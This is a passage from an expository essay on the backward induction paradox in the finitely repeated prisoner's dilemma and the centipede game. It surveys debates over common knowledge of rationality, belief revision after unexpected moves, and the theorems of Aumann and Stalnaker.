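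Suppose that Player 1 passes at the start, and Player 2, who had been sure that she wouldn't, concludes that she is choosing at random. He then expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 from passing, so he passes. Now suppose that Player 1 is rational and thinks there is a 30% chance that he will reason like this and a 70% chance that he will stop. She gets 3 points in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so she expects 0.2 from passing, which is more than she would get by stopping. Both players are rational, and common belief in rationality holds until she passes.

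Player 2 could have explained player 1's move differently. If he thought she was rational but expected him to play at random, he should also pass. If he guessed that she was hoping to be taken for irrational, he should stop. Ben-Porath thinks it is hard to show that one of these explanations is clearly more plausible than the others once common belief in rationality has broken down. In round two, Ann can explain Ben's cooperation in the same ways. If she guesses that he is counting on her to misread him, she will defect.

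The theorem doesn't directly cover the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players move simultaneously and many histories lead to the same total. Ben-Porath says his model of beliefs extends easily to such games, and the deletion procedure gives the same results we found by hand. In two rounds, constant defection weakly dominates Ann's plan to follow Ben, because she never gains by cooperating in the last round and loses if he cooperates first. Once we delete that plan and every other plan to cooperate in round two, Ben has no reason to cooperate in round one. In three rounds her plan survives, because it does better than constant defection if Ben would reward her.

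### What would restore constant defection

Ben-Porath then found two further assumptions that are enough to make the outcome that of a Nash equilibrium. The first is common belief that each player gives positive probability to the other's true strategy and beliefs. The second is common belief about which strategies and beliefs each player considers possible. Neither player has to know what the other will do. In a centipede game of any length, the first assumption is enough by itself, as Ben-Porath notes in the working paper.

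Stuart (1997), in *Common belief of rationality in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, studied Ann and Ben's game, drawing on Bernheim, Pearce, and Aumann and Brandenburger. The first addition is sufficient there too, and the reason is easiest to see in the three-round chain. Suppose Ann thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that Ben will cooperate once and then defect, and otherwise expects him always to defect. If he cooperates, only the first possibility remains, so she expects him to defect in round two and defects herself. If Ben knew this, he would not cooperate in round one.

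The general argument applies the proof that players always defect in equilibrium to every course of play that is possible given Ann's and Ben's beliefs, their beliefs about each other's beliefs, and so on. Suppose the latest cooperative move in any of these courses of play is Ann's. She gave some chance to everything that has happened so far, so she still holds her initial beliefs, updated on what she has seen. She therefore expects no cooperation after her own move and, as in equilibrium, would do better to defect.

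Ben's cooperative first move therefore requires that someone has ruled out something true, or thinks that someone has. Ann ruled out something true because she trusted the standard argument completely. That certainty is hard to defend, since rational people can reach Ben's strategy by the steps above. In some other games, players can fail to reach an equilibrium even without false beliefs. Battigalli and Bonanno describe a four-player game whose only equilibrium outcome gives everyone 7 points. The players can finish with 2, 2, 2 and 10 even if they are all rational, none of them holds a false belief, and both facts are common belief.

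None of these additions guarantees backward induction in every game, and Ben-Porath could not find an attractive set of assumptions that would do so if players always made the moves they intended. So he allowed for slips of the hand. Suppose it is common belief at the outset that everyone is rational, that every outcome has some chance of occurring, and that the chance of a slip at any move is very small. Then the players choose their backward induction strategies. They never have to give up their belief in each other's rationality, because they can always attribute an unexpected move to a slip. If Ann reasoned this way, she would think that Ben had meant to defect in round one and would defect in round two, so she would defect as well.

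## Does a cooperative first move undermine the argument for defecting?

In the three-round game, Ann was so sure of the standard argument that when Ben cooperated, she stopped believing he was rational. In the late 1980s, several economists and philosophers turned this reaction into an objection to it. The induction's conclusion that Ben has nothing to gain by cooperating in round one assumes that Ann would still believe he is rational afterwards. But she would have just seen him cooperate, which no rational player in his position does if the induction is right.

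Asheim and Brunnschweiler (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, credit the economists Kaushik Basu and Philip Reny with introducing the objection, and cite a related 1957 remark by Luce and Raiffa. The economist Ken Binmore raised it for Rosenthal's centipede, and his *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) deals with games in which one player's move can give the others valuable information. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden raised it for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma itself in *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989).

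### The objection step by step

Suppose rationality is common knowledge between Ann and Ben. The objection then runs as follows.

1. Whether Ben should cooperate in round one depends on what Ann would do in round two if he did.
2. According to the induction, she would defect, because she would still believe that Ben is rational, that he believes she is rational, and so on.
3. But a rational Ben with all the beliefs that the induction ascribes to him would have defected in round one. If he cooperates, either he is not rational or he lacks one of those beliefs.
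4. Ann can work this out. After his move she has to give up something she believed about him, and the induction doesn't settle what.
5. Ben can work this out before he moves. He can't take it for granted that Ann would defect in round two, so he has no proof that defecting in round one is best for him.

The objectors accept the conclusion of the backward induction and ask what Ann should think of someone who acts against it. They can therefore treat Ben's move as evidence against Ann's beliefs without refuting the induction.

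Binmore later made the point more generally in *Rationality and Backward Induction* (1997). A rational player stays on the equilibrium path because of what he thinks would happen if he left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and Binmore argues that the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality when planning their responses. Any model of a player therefore "must be rich enough to encompass irrational behavior as well as rational behavior". By then, he thought most people in the field accepted his main claim that rational players would not *necessarily* use their backward induction strategies after a deviation.

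Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, separates two expectations that the objectors find unreasonable. The first is that each player will act rationally at every point in the game, including points that only irrational play could reach. This could fail because a long stretch of irrational play may weaken a player's disposition to choose well. After eight rounds of cooperation, for example, Ben might cooperate in round nine out of habit. The second is that every player will keep trusting in the others' future rationality, whatever the others have done. This could fail much earlier, since one cooperative move may be enough to make Ann doubt Ben's future rationality. Rabinowicz considers the second problem more important.

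Pettit and Sugden add that Ben might cooperate on purpose, to signal that he is willing to go on cooperating, and the two may then play tit-for-tat for a while. He risks little, since he finishes with 9 points instead of 10 if Ann defects throughout. If she cooperates from round two for as long as he does, he can cooperate through round nine, defect in round ten and finish with 29.

### How much doubt is enough

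Ben's move can matter even if Ann keeps some confidence in him. Asheim and Brunnschweiler calculate how much doubt is needed in a three-move centipede game. Player 1 can leave at once, which gives her 2 points and Player 2 nothing. If she stays in, Player 2 can stop, which gives her 1 and him 3, or continue. If he continues, she ends the game by either taking 4 and leaving him 2 or accepting 3 and giving him 5. By backward induction, she would take the 4, so he would stop, so she leaves at once.

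Suppose she stays in anyway. Player 2 can get 3 points for certain by stopping. Continuing gets him 5 if she gives up a point at the end and 2 if she doesn't, so it is worthwhile if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that somebody who has departed from backward induction once will do so again. Player 1 gets 2 by leaving. Staying in gets her 4 if Player 2 continues and 1 if he stops, so she should stay in if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that he will continue. She need not intend to give up a point at the end, as long as he thinks she might.

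In the same example, the objection cannot arise if a third person, with the same payoffs as Player 1, makes the last move in her place. Player 1's decision to stay in is then no evidence about what this third person will do, so Player 2 has no reason to change his mind and should stop. Asheim and Brunnschweiler take this point from an earlier paper by Dufwenberg and Van Essen and look for a general method consistent with it. The deletion procedure in Ben-Porath's theorem is not, because it lets Player 2 continue in both versions of the game. When they also require that each player's beliefs about different opponents be independent, only the backward induction strategies survive in games where everybody moves once and no two outcomes tie. When somebody moves more than once, other outcomes can survive.

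The objection applies to Ann and Ben's game because each of them moves ten times. If a stranger replaced Ben after round one, Ann would learn nothing about the stranger from Ben's cooperation, and Ben would have nothing to gain from influencing her.

Doubt about an opponent's beliefs may also give a player reason to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player who is certain that her opponent is rational may still have reason to cooperate often if she thinks he might believe that she doubts his rationality.

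### What the objection leaves open

Once Ann has given up something she believed about Ben, her best move in round two depends on what she believes instead, so the objection doesn't show that she should cooperate. The table gives three possibilities with nine rounds left to play.

| What Ann now expects of Ben | Most she can get if she cooperates in round two | Most she can get if she defects in round two |
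|---|---|---|
| He slipped, and will defect from now on | 8 | 9 |
| He will cooperate in every round, whatever she does | 43 | 45 |
| He will cooperate until she defects, and then always defect | 29 | 13 |

She should cooperate only in the last case. In the middle case, Ben is plainly irrational, but Ann then has a reason to exploit him in all nine rounds. So the objection makes it uncertain whether she will defect in round two, but it doesn't make defecting unreasonable. Ben can draw up the same table before round one. If he expects Ann to regard his cooperation as a slip, or to take him for a fool, he does better to defect, and the objection gives him no reason to rule out either reaction. It therefore doesn't show that defecting from the start is irrational.

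The objectors also could not strengthen their case by proving that it is rational for Ben to cooperate first. If both players knew of such a proof, Ann would expect a rational Ben to cooperate, so his move would give her no reason to doubt his rationality. She would apply the induction to the remaining nine rounds and defect. Ben would then have lost a point by cooperating and gained nothing, so cooperating would not have been rational after all. His move can make Ann doubt his rationality only if she didn't expect it from a rational player.

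The objection shows that the argument for constant defection is incomplete. Players who share a belief in each other's rationality before the game may still defect throughout, and may have good reasons to, but the backward induction argument also requires an assumption about what they would believe after an unexpected move.

### Do the assumptions contradict themselves?

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri went further than Binmore, Pettit and Sugden. In her 1989 paper *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction*, she argued that if the players have common knowledge of the whole theory of the game, including one another's rationality, the theory contradicts itself. In Ann and Ben's game, common knowledge of rationality lets Ann deduce that Ben defects in round one. If he cooperates, what she knows implies that he defected, although she has just seen him cooperate.

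Players who know less can avoid this. Bicchieri later proved that in games where players move one at a time, they will follow backward induction if two conditions hold (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge*). Each player must be rational, know that he is rational, and know the game. Whoever is about to move must also know what the next mover will know when his turn comes. The last mover then needs to know nothing about anyone else, the mover before her needs to know only what she knows, and so on back to the start, which means those who move earliest know the most about the others.

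In Ann and Ben's case, this explains how she could see him cooperate and still defect without inconsistency. For the induction in round two, she needs eight layers of belief about rationality. Suppose she has these eight and no opinion about any further layer. They imply that Ben has the first seven, which is enough to make him defect from round three on. But he would need nine layers to see that he should defect in round one. She can therefore explain his cooperation by supposing that he is perfectly rational but lacked the last two. She keeps all the beliefs she needs, and defects. With common knowledge, she couldn't explain it this way, because she would be certain that he had all nine.

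Bicchieri suggested that the contradiction might explain play outside the Nash equilibrium. *Inconsistencies in extensive games*, a reply to her, shows that a contradiction follows even if the players have only the minimal beliefs that backward induction requires, so common knowledge isn't the cause. It concludes that such inconsistencies don't support play outside equilibrium, but show that a description of the players must include how they revise their beliefs. This seems right. Anything follows from a contradiction, so we can't infer from one that Ben will cooperate rather than defect.

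Part of the difficulty comes from the word "knowledge". Nobody can know something false, so if Ann knows that Ben will defect, he will, and the question of what she would know if he cooperated has no answer. Beliefs can be false, even when people are certain of them. Asheim and Brunnschweiler model this with a ranked list of beliefs. Ann's first belief might assign zero probability to Ben cooperating, while her second, which she uses only if events refute the first, allows for it. If Ben cooperates in round one, she can use the second belief in round two without contradiction.

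The assumptions may still defeat themselves in a more practical sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Bicchieri and the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose Ben could deduce that a certain "irrational" opening would lead a rational Ann to cooperate in almost every later round. The assumptions would then imply both that he should always defect and that he would do better if he didn't. The argument depends on that deduction, but the table above shows that Ben can't make it just from knowing that his move will surprise Ann. He also has to know that she will interpret the move as an offer to cooperate.

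### What "rational" covers

The philosopher J. Howard Sobel thought that the critics escaped the paradox only by misreading its assumptions. In *Backward-Induction Arguments* (1993), he distinguishes an *indicative* reading of the conditions on the players from a *subjunctive* one.

The difference is easiest to see in ordinary conditional sentences. Suppose a careful bookkeeper has signed off a ledger. We might say, "If there is a mistake in the ledger, she missed it," but also, "If there had been a mistake in the ledger, she would have caught it." Both are reasonable. In the indicative sentence, we consider learning that there is a mistake and revise our opinion of her. In the subjunctive one, we keep assuming that she is careful and consider what she would have done if the ledger had contained a mistake.

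The objectors ask what Ann would conclude on finding out that Ben really had cooperated, and she would naturally think less of his rationality or his beliefs. Sobel proposes stating the assumptions in the subjunctive from the start. Ben would choose rationally in every round, including those that don't occur, even if he had made any number of mistakes before it. Ann would go on believing this about him, whatever he had done. The description of the players then includes what Ann would believe in round two, which is that Ben will choose rationally from then on and that he believes the same of her. She would therefore defect, and Ben, knowing this, defects in round one.

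We can't dismiss the subjunctive assumptions as a trick, because Ben has to reason subjunctively anyway. To compare his two moves, he has to consider what would happen if he made the one he won't make. If we treat "if Ben cooperates, Ann will defect" as false only when he cooperates and she doesn't defect, it is automatically true, because he is going to defect. But "if Ben cooperates, Ann will cooperate" is then true for the same reason, so neither sentence helps him decide.

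The assumptions require players to treat past mistakes as no guide to future ones, and it is harder to say whether anyone could reasonably do that. After one cooperative move, they might. If each player makes the wrong move by accident once in a hundred rounds, Ann can easily believe that Ben has just slipped. But the induction also covers the history in which both have cooperated for eight rounds. To still believe that both are rational, Ann would have to attribute their moves to sixteen separate accidents, which has a probability of 1 in 10^32. Almost any other explanation would be more likely, and the case for defecting in round one depends on how she would reason in that situation.

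Sobel holds that constant defection follows for ideal players whose trust in each other could survive anything, but he doesn't claim that real people are like this. He solves the paradox by stressing that the argument has only limited implications for ordinary, imperfect players. The critics can accept his claim about ideal players and still say that ordinary rationality, even when it is common knowledge at the start, doesn't require such trust. So he and the critics disagree less than it first appears.

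### A defence that needs less trust

Rabinowicz looked for a defence of backward induction that doesn't require the players to stay confident whatever happens. In *Backward induction in games* (2000), he says that a logical reconstruction of the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1995 defence makes its mistake clear. His own defence covers *BI-terminating* games, such as the centipede, in which the move that backward induction recommends always ends the game. Broome and Rabinowicz give a revised argument for the centipede in *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999).

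They grant that common belief in rationality may collapse if somebody plays irrationally. They assume only that the players start with this common belief and keep it as long as nobody makes an irrational move. In the three-move centipede, suppose it were rational for Player 1 to stay in. Player 2 would then have no reason to doubt her rationality. He would expect her to take the 4 points at the end, so he would stop to get 3 rather than 2. Player 1 would finish with 1 point, when she could have had 2 by leaving. So staying in is not rational, and she leaves at once. The same argument applies to longer centipedes, with more steps.

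This argument avoids the objection. The objectors describe how Player 2 would react to an irrational move, whereas Broome and Rabinowicz rely only on how he would react to a rational one. The restriction to games of this kind matters because once Player 1 has left with her 2 points, nobody's beliefs can affect her payoff. In other games, the recommended move leads to further play, and its value may depend on what the other players would think of it.

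Defecting in round one doesn't end Ann and Ben's game, so the game is not BI-terminating. The reasoning still applies, because each player can secure 1 point a round by always defecting, whatever the other believes. Suppose it were rational for Ben to cooperate in round one. Ann would remain confident in his rationality, and by the same argument applied to the nine-round game, both would defect from then on, giving him 9 points from those rounds. Always defecting would have given him more in round one and at least 9 points from the rest, so cooperating was not rational.

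But if Ben cooperates anyway, the argument has no bearing on what Ann should believe, because he has made an irrational move and the assumption that she trusts him no longer applies. She is free to defect or cooperate, depending on how she explains his move. So Broome and Rabinowicz's method supports the standard conclusion about the first move but does not settle the second.

The critics have a reply even for the first move. Ann can see what Ben does but not why. In the three-round game, Ben cooperated because he expected her to be a Follower. His move was rational given that belief, but she concluded that he was irrational. Broome and Rabinowicz's assumption rules out this mistake, since it requires her to keep her confidence in his rationality after every rational move, including one she would never have expected from a rational player. The assumption is reasonable if the two know each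 other's reasons. If they know only that both are rational, Ann could easily lose confidence in Ben even though his move was rational.

### A fallacy, or a surprise exam?

The philosopher John Carroll argues in *The Backward Induction Argument* (2000) that it is a fallacy to infer constant defection from assumptions about rational and suitably informed players. Further assumptions can make the inference valid, but he argues that rational players must then have beliefs we would not expect of them, which makes the argument much less useful for predicting how they will behave.

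Carroll's charge of fallacy and Sobel's defence are compatible, because Carroll judges the argument without the subjunctive assumptions and Sobel adds them. In the test case, if we know only that Ann and Ben are rational and well informed as things actually go, we can't infer what Ann would believe after a cooperative first move. If we add that she would still trust him completely, defection follows, but so does the odd result that she would still be confident in him after eight rounds of cooperation. Whether to call the original argument invalid or incomplete then depends mostly on how generously we read it.

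The philosopher Luc Bovens (1997), in *The backward induction argument for the finite iterated prisoner's dilemma*, observes that even people who find the argument compelling hesitate to recommend constant defection to players who are about to start. He also notes that the argument resembles the surprise exam, a classroom version of the hangman's paradox that Nash mentioned. A teacher announces an exam for a day next week that the students won't be able to predict, and the students rule out Friday, then Thursday and so on, as the prisoner did.

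Binmore thinks the philosopher W. V. Quine solved the surprise exam puzzle long ago, and Quine's solution closely resembles the objection to backward induction. When the students rule out a Friday exam, they assume that on Thursday evening they would still believe the teacher's announcement. But if there had been no exam by then, the announcement would imply both that the exam was the next day and that they couldn't know it was. They could not sensibly be certain of both, so they would have to doubt the teacher. Once they doubted that there would be an exam at all, one on Friday would surprise them. So they can't rule out Friday, which they must do before they can rule out the earlier days. Backward induction similarly assumes that Ann would keep believing in Ben's rationality even after he had given her reason to doubt it.

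The parallel is imperfect in two ways. First, ruling out a Friday exam requires a belief about someone else, but ruling out cooperation in round ten does not, so the problem in the game begins only in round nine. Second, the students conclude that there will be no exam, and every day without one is consistent with that. They have no reason to question their conclusion until an exam takes place or only Friday is left, whereas Ann concludes that Ben will defect, and he can prove her wrong in the first round.

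## Did Aumann prove that rational players must follow backward induction?

In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if players move one at a time and their rationality is common knowledge, they reach the backward induction outcome. Binmore, one of Aumann's main critics, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises. The dispute is about the premises, especially what "rational" should mean at points in the game that rational players never reach, such as Ann's position once Ben has cooperated.

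### States, knowledge and rationality

Aumann starts with a set of *states*, each of which gives every player a complete strategy. For each player, the model divides the states into groups, and the player knows only which group contains the actual state. Ann's strategy is the same throughout each of her groups, so she always knows her own strategy, but Ben's may vary within one of her groups.

Game theorists call a point at which someone has to move a *node*. With that word, the other definitions, as given in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), come to this:

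- Ann *knows* a fact if it holds in every state of the group she is in. The actual state is in that group, so whatever she knows is true.
- A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- Ann is *rational* if there is no node of hers at which she knows that another strategy would give her more from there on.

The theorem is that in every state where rationality is common knowledge, each player's strategy is the one that backward induction recommends.

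This kind of rationality allows Ann to keep a poor strategy as long as she isn't certain that some particular alternative is better. But it is demanding in another way, because it applies at all her nodes, including those she knows play will never reach. Aumann calls this *substantive rationality*, in contrast to *material rationality*, which requires good choices only at the nodes that play reaches.

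### The proof in three moves

The three-move centipede game from the discussion of doubt shows how the proof works. Ann now moves first and last, and Ben moves in between.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves at once | 2 | 0 |
| Ann stays in, Ben stops | 1 | 3 |
| Ann stays in, Ben continues, Ann takes the 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Ann stays in, Ben continues, Ann gives up a point | 3 | 5 |

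Take any state in which rationality is common knowledge.

1. At her last node, Ann gets 4 or 3, and nothing about Ben affects the comparison. If her strategy were to give up the point, she would know of a better one. Since she is rational, her strategy is to take the 4.
2. Ben knows that Ann is rational, so she takes the 4 in every state he considers possible. He therefore knows that he would get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. Since he is rational, his strategy is to stop.
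3. Ann knows that Ben is rational and that he knows she is. She can therefore work out step 2, and she knows that staying in would give her 1. She leaves and gets 2.

In a longer game, the proof repeats this reasoning node by node back to the start. Aumann also has to assume that no player gets the same payoff from two endings that are both still possible when that player moves. Otherwise more than one move might be consistent with backward induction.

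Aumann's premise, common knowledge of rationality, can be true, which matters because Bicchieri had argued that common knowledge of the whole theory of the game contradicts itself. The premise holds in a model with only one state, in which Ann leaves, Ben would stop, and Ann would take the 4. Both players know the state and neither could do better at any node, so their rationality is common knowledge.

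In this state, Ben never gets to move. Under Aumann's definition, whether his plan to stop is rational depends on what he knows at the start of play, when he knows that Ann will leave. It doesn't depend on what he would think if he saw her stay in.

In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction* (1994), Dieter Balkenborg and Eyal Winter looked for the weakest condition on rationality that still gives backward induction in Aumann's framework. They treated each node as if a separate agent controlled it, and concluded that each agent must know that the agents at later nodes are rational, but needn't know this about earlier ones. So Ben must be sure that Ann's last move will be rational, whatever he thinks of her first. But Ann makes both moves, and it is hard to see why Ben should stay sure of the last one after watching her make a mistake.

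### When both players move at once

Aumann's theorem doesn't directly cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the players move simultaneously in each round. In the centipede game, once later play is settled, the player at each node chooses between known payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, settling later play still leaves Ann with a one-round game in which her payoff depends on a move she can't see. In general, such a game may have several reasonable moves.

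In *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction*, Bonanno (2013) explains that Antonio Penta and Andrés Perea have each extended backward induction to games of this kind, then gives his own version. Perea assumes that players have *common belief in future rationality*, meaning that whatever has happened so far, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from now on, believes that they believe the same about everyone else, and so on.

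To apply Aumann's proof to Ann and Ben, we need to add only that defecting is better against either move. At each step of the induction from round ten back to round one, Ann then knows that defecting will give her more, although she can't see Ben's move in that round. So if rationality is common knowledge, both plan to defect after every history. Many histories lead to the same total payoff, which would violate Aumann's assumption about ties, but the conclusion still holds because defecting is strictly better at every step.

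Common knowledge of rationality, in Aumann's sense, therefore implies constant defection in the repeated dilemma. It also implies that Ann's strategy is to defect in round two if Ben cooperates in round one. The second conclusion depends on how we judge her plan for a situation she knows won't arise.

### Stalnaker's opposite theorem

In 1998, game theorists and philosophers discussed backward induction at a round table during a conference on rationality and knowledge. According to the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated the theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker then stated the theorem that it does not. Both theorems were correct, although the two men seemed to be using the same definitions.

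Stalnaker had already argued in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deciding what to do requires reasoning about situations one knows will never occur. He adds in *Belief revision in games* (1998) that whether a choice is rational depends on both what the player believes now and how he would revise his beliefs after a surprise.

Halpern illustrates the disagreement with a game that has the same order of moves as the centipede game, but with payoffs that make the players' interests coincide.

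| How the game ends | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann leaves at once | 2 | 2 |
| Ann stays in, Ben stops | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stays in, Ben continues, Ann stops | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Under backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose Ann stops at once, Ben would stop if he got the chance, Ann would continue at her last node, and both know all this. Ann is rational at her first node, since she knows that if she continued, Ben would stop and she would get 1. She is also rational at her last node, where she would choose 3 over 0.

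Ben's plan to stop is irrational by Aumann's definition, because he already knows that Ann would continue at the end and that continuing would therefore give him 3 if the game reached his node. So by that definition, rationality is not common knowledge. Stalnaker's definition depends instead on what Ben would believe if Ann did stay in. He would have to give up his belief that she would leave, and he might also stop being sure of her last move. If he thinks she may stop at the end, he no longer knows that continuing is better, because it could leave him with nothing. His plan to stop is therefore rational by Stalnaker's definition. Both players are then rational at every node, this is common knowledge, and they get 2 points each when they could have had 3.

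Halpern's model covers both definitions. For each state and node, it specifies the nearest state in which play reaches that node, and we ask whether the player who moves there would be choosing rationally in that nearest state. If play reaches the node anyway, the nearest state is the actual one. If not, the players' planned moves from that node on stay the same, but their beliefs about one another's plans can change. Ben can therefore come to doubt that Ann will make a last move that she still intends to make.

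We get Aumann's theorem back if we assume that considering an unreached node never leads a player to think a later move is possible when he had previously ruled it out. Halpern therefore concludes that Aumann and Stalnaker differ over how to interpret the statement that a player *would* be rational *if* play reached a node. Aumann keeps Ben's opinion of Ann's later moves fixed, much as Sobel's subjunctive assumptions do, while Stalnaker allows her surprising move to change it.

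Both definitions are coherent, but Stalnaker's is better suited to round two of the dilemma. If Ben has cooperated, we want to know what Ann should think now, whereas under Aumann's definition we judge her plan only by what she knew before he cooperated.

### Binmore's reply and Aumann's second proof

Binmore replied to Aumann in *A Note on Backward Induction* (1996), using the centipede game as his main example, and went into more detail in his 1997 paper. Aumann had insisted that his conclusions did not apply to what players would do off the backward induction path. Binmore thought this undermined Aumann's argument, because Ann can judge whether leaving is rational only by comparing it with what would happen if she stayed in. If we can't say anything about what would happen then, we can't say that leaving is rational.

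His example is a second Nash equilibrium of the three-move centipede, in which Ann leaves and Ben plans to continue with probability 1/3. As we saw, Ann then does equally well by staying in or leaving, so either choice is rational. Ben's plan also makes sense if, on seeing Ann stay in, he would believe there is a one-in-three chance that she will give up a point at the end, since he is then indifferent too. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality before play gives us no reason to reject this equilibrium, and he thinks it is more relevant to the centipede puzzle than the subgame-perfect one.

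Aumann replied in the same journal that the objection was unsound. Two years later, his *On the Centipede Game* (1998) avoided the objection by proving that common knowledge of *material* rationality is enough to make Ann leave the centipede game at once. The proof doesn't require anybody to be rational at nodes that play never reaches.

The proof considers the last node that play could reach and shows that it must be the first one. Suppose that rationality is common knowledge and that in some state play gets to Ann's last node, where she takes the 4. When Ben moved, he knew that Ann would choose rationally if he continued, so he knew he would get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping. Being rational, he would have stopped, so play can't get to Ann's last node. Now suppose play gets to Ben's node. When Ann made her first move, she knew that play could go no further than Ben's node, so she knew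 that staying in would give her 1. She would have left instead. The same argument works for a centipede of any length.

The proof that players always defect in Nash equilibrium carries over to the repeated dilemma in the same way. Suppose somebody cooperates in a state where rationality is common knowledge. Whoever cooperates last knows that nobody will cooperate later, so she knows that she would get more by defecting from that round on. A rational player wouldn't cooperate there, so nobody cooperates in any round. We haven't assumed anything about how Ann would react to a cooperative first move, so even if we accept Stalnaker's point about unreached nodes, common knowledge of rationality leads to ten rounds of defection.

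Aumann requires players to be rational given what they know when they move. He uses an example with three states to show why judging them by what they knew at the start isn't enough. In the first state, Ann stays in, Ben continues, and Ann takes the 4. Before play, Ben can't distinguish this state from a second one, in which Ann leaves at once but would give up a point if she reached her last node. Continuing would be better against that strategy, so at the start he doesn't know that stopping is better. But when Ann stays in, he learns that he is not in the second state, so he should stop. If we ignore what he has learned, both players count as materially rational in all three states, and this is common knowledge, yet Ann stays in in the first state.

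Aumann says he spelled out a long proof of a simple idea because the subject is tricky and he had made mistakes in it more than once. Binmore had little patience with such formal work. He thought authors in this field almost always analyse their models correctly and that the real issue is whether they have chosen the right model.

The second proof only partly answers Binmore. It shows that Ann can't stay in if rationality is common knowledge. The objectors had said nobody could prove this without assuming something about a surprised Ben. But the proof doesn't show what Ben would have done if she had stayed in, so it is compatible with Binmore's equilibrium, where Ann also leaves. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore argued that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge" suitably.

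Aumann's result depends heavily on the word "knowledge", which he warns must mean absolute certainty and not just belief with probability one. In the three-round dilemma described earlier, both players were rational, each was certain before play that the other was, and so on at every level, yet Ben cooperated in the first round. This doesn't contradict Aumann, because Ann was also certain that Ben would always defect, and she was wrong. In Aumann's model, nobody can be certain of something false, so players can learn from one another's moves, but no move can contradict what they already know.

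### Which beliefs have to survive a surprise

Real players can be certain of something false, so we need to ask whether a shared *belief* in rationality could last through the whole game. Reny, one of the economists who first raised the objection to backward induction, proves in *Common Belief and the Theory of Games with Perfect Information* (1993) that, outside a small class of games, players cannot have common belief in rationality at every node.

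The three-move centipede is one of the games where players can't keep a shared belief in each other's rationality throughout. If Ben were sure to keep that belief on his turn, he would stop there, and Ann would foresee this and leave at the start. If she stays in, Ben can't go on believing that she is rational and foresaw his reply, so the shared belief ends with her first move.

Anyone who wants to derive backward induction from players' beliefs therefore has to say which part of their shared belief they keep after an unexpected move. Several authors have given similar answers, all of which involve players trusting that later moves will be rational.

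Dov Samet proposed a condition for backward induction in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1996). Hypothetical knowledge is what a player would know if something happened that he knows won't happen. Ordinary common knowledge of rationality doesn't limit what players would know in such cases, so Samet adds a chain of hypotheses. In the centipede game, if play got to Ben's node, he would be rational there, and he would suppose that if play went on to Ann's last node, she would be rational too.

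Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, judges each move by the beliefs the player holds when the game reaches that node. He finds that common belief in rationality before play doesn't imply backward induction, even if the belief is true. He derives backward induction by adding a "forward belief" condition, which requires players to still believe, after revising their beliefs, that those who move later will choose rationally.

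Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper start from a similar idea in *Keep "Hoping" for Rationality* (2009). They define rationality so that it concerns only the decisions a player still has ahead of her, which means a player can be irrational at the start of the game and rational later. Ben can learn that Ann has just made a mistake and still consistently believe that she is rational from now on. They call a belief *stable* if the player would keep it however the game went. They show that players follow backward induction if they are rational and it is common knowledge that each has a stable belief in the others' rationality. This condition is weaker than Aumann's, and it allows for Stalnaker's point that players may learn things they didn't expect.

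These conditions all apply to games in which players move one at a time. For games with simultaneous rounds, Perea's common belief in future rationality leads to the same result. If Ann satisfies it, she defects in round two whatever Ben did in round one, because she believes that he will choose rationally from then on and that he believes the same of her.

The conditions are consistent, which answers the objection that backward induction is self-refuting. But like Sobel's assumptions, they require Ann to ignore Ben's past moves when she predicts his future ones. A player could just as reasonably revise her beliefs by looking for a way the surprising move could have been rational, as strong belief in rationality requires.

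### When Ben has already cooperated

If rationality had been common knowledge between Ann and Ben when they started, Ben would have defected in round one. He cooperated, so it wasn't common knowledge. Ann can't tell from the theorem which part of the assumption was false. She may have been convinced that rationality was common knowledge, but she never knew it in Aumann's sense, because only true things can be known in that sense.

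Aumann's theorem doesn't determine what Ann does after Ben cooperates in the first round. It does imply that her strategy is to defect after a cooperative first move, but only for states where rationality is common knowledge, and Ben defects in all of those. Once he cooperates, Ann knows she is in some other state, where the theorem doesn't restrict what she plans or believes. She may defect because she trusts Ben to be rational from now on, or cooperate because she thinks he will reward her.

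## What should a player conclude when the opponent cooperates in the first round?

Ben's cooperation shows Ann that she was wrong about something, and what she should do in round two depends on what she was wrong about. At least five explanations fit his move.

Ben may have cooperated by mistake. He may care about something other than his own points. For instance, if he cares about the two players' combined total, he does better by cooperating whatever Ann does, because the total is 6 instead of 5 if she cooperates and 5 instead of 2 if she defects. He may reciprocate out of habit. He may be trying to persuade Ann to cooperate, in which case he will probably cooperate again in round two to give her a chance to respond. Or he may hope to lure her into cooperating in round two so that he can defect against her.

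| Why Ben cooperated | What he will do next | Ann's best move in round two |
|---|---|---|
| He slipped | Defect in every round | Defect |
| He wants the highest combined total | Cooperate in every round | Defect |
| He plays tit-for-tat out of habit | Defect in round two, because Ann defected in round one, and then keep copying her last move | Cooperate |
| He wants to persuade her | Cooperate in round two, and then continue unless she defects from that round on | Cooperate |
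| He set a lure | Defect in every round | Defect |

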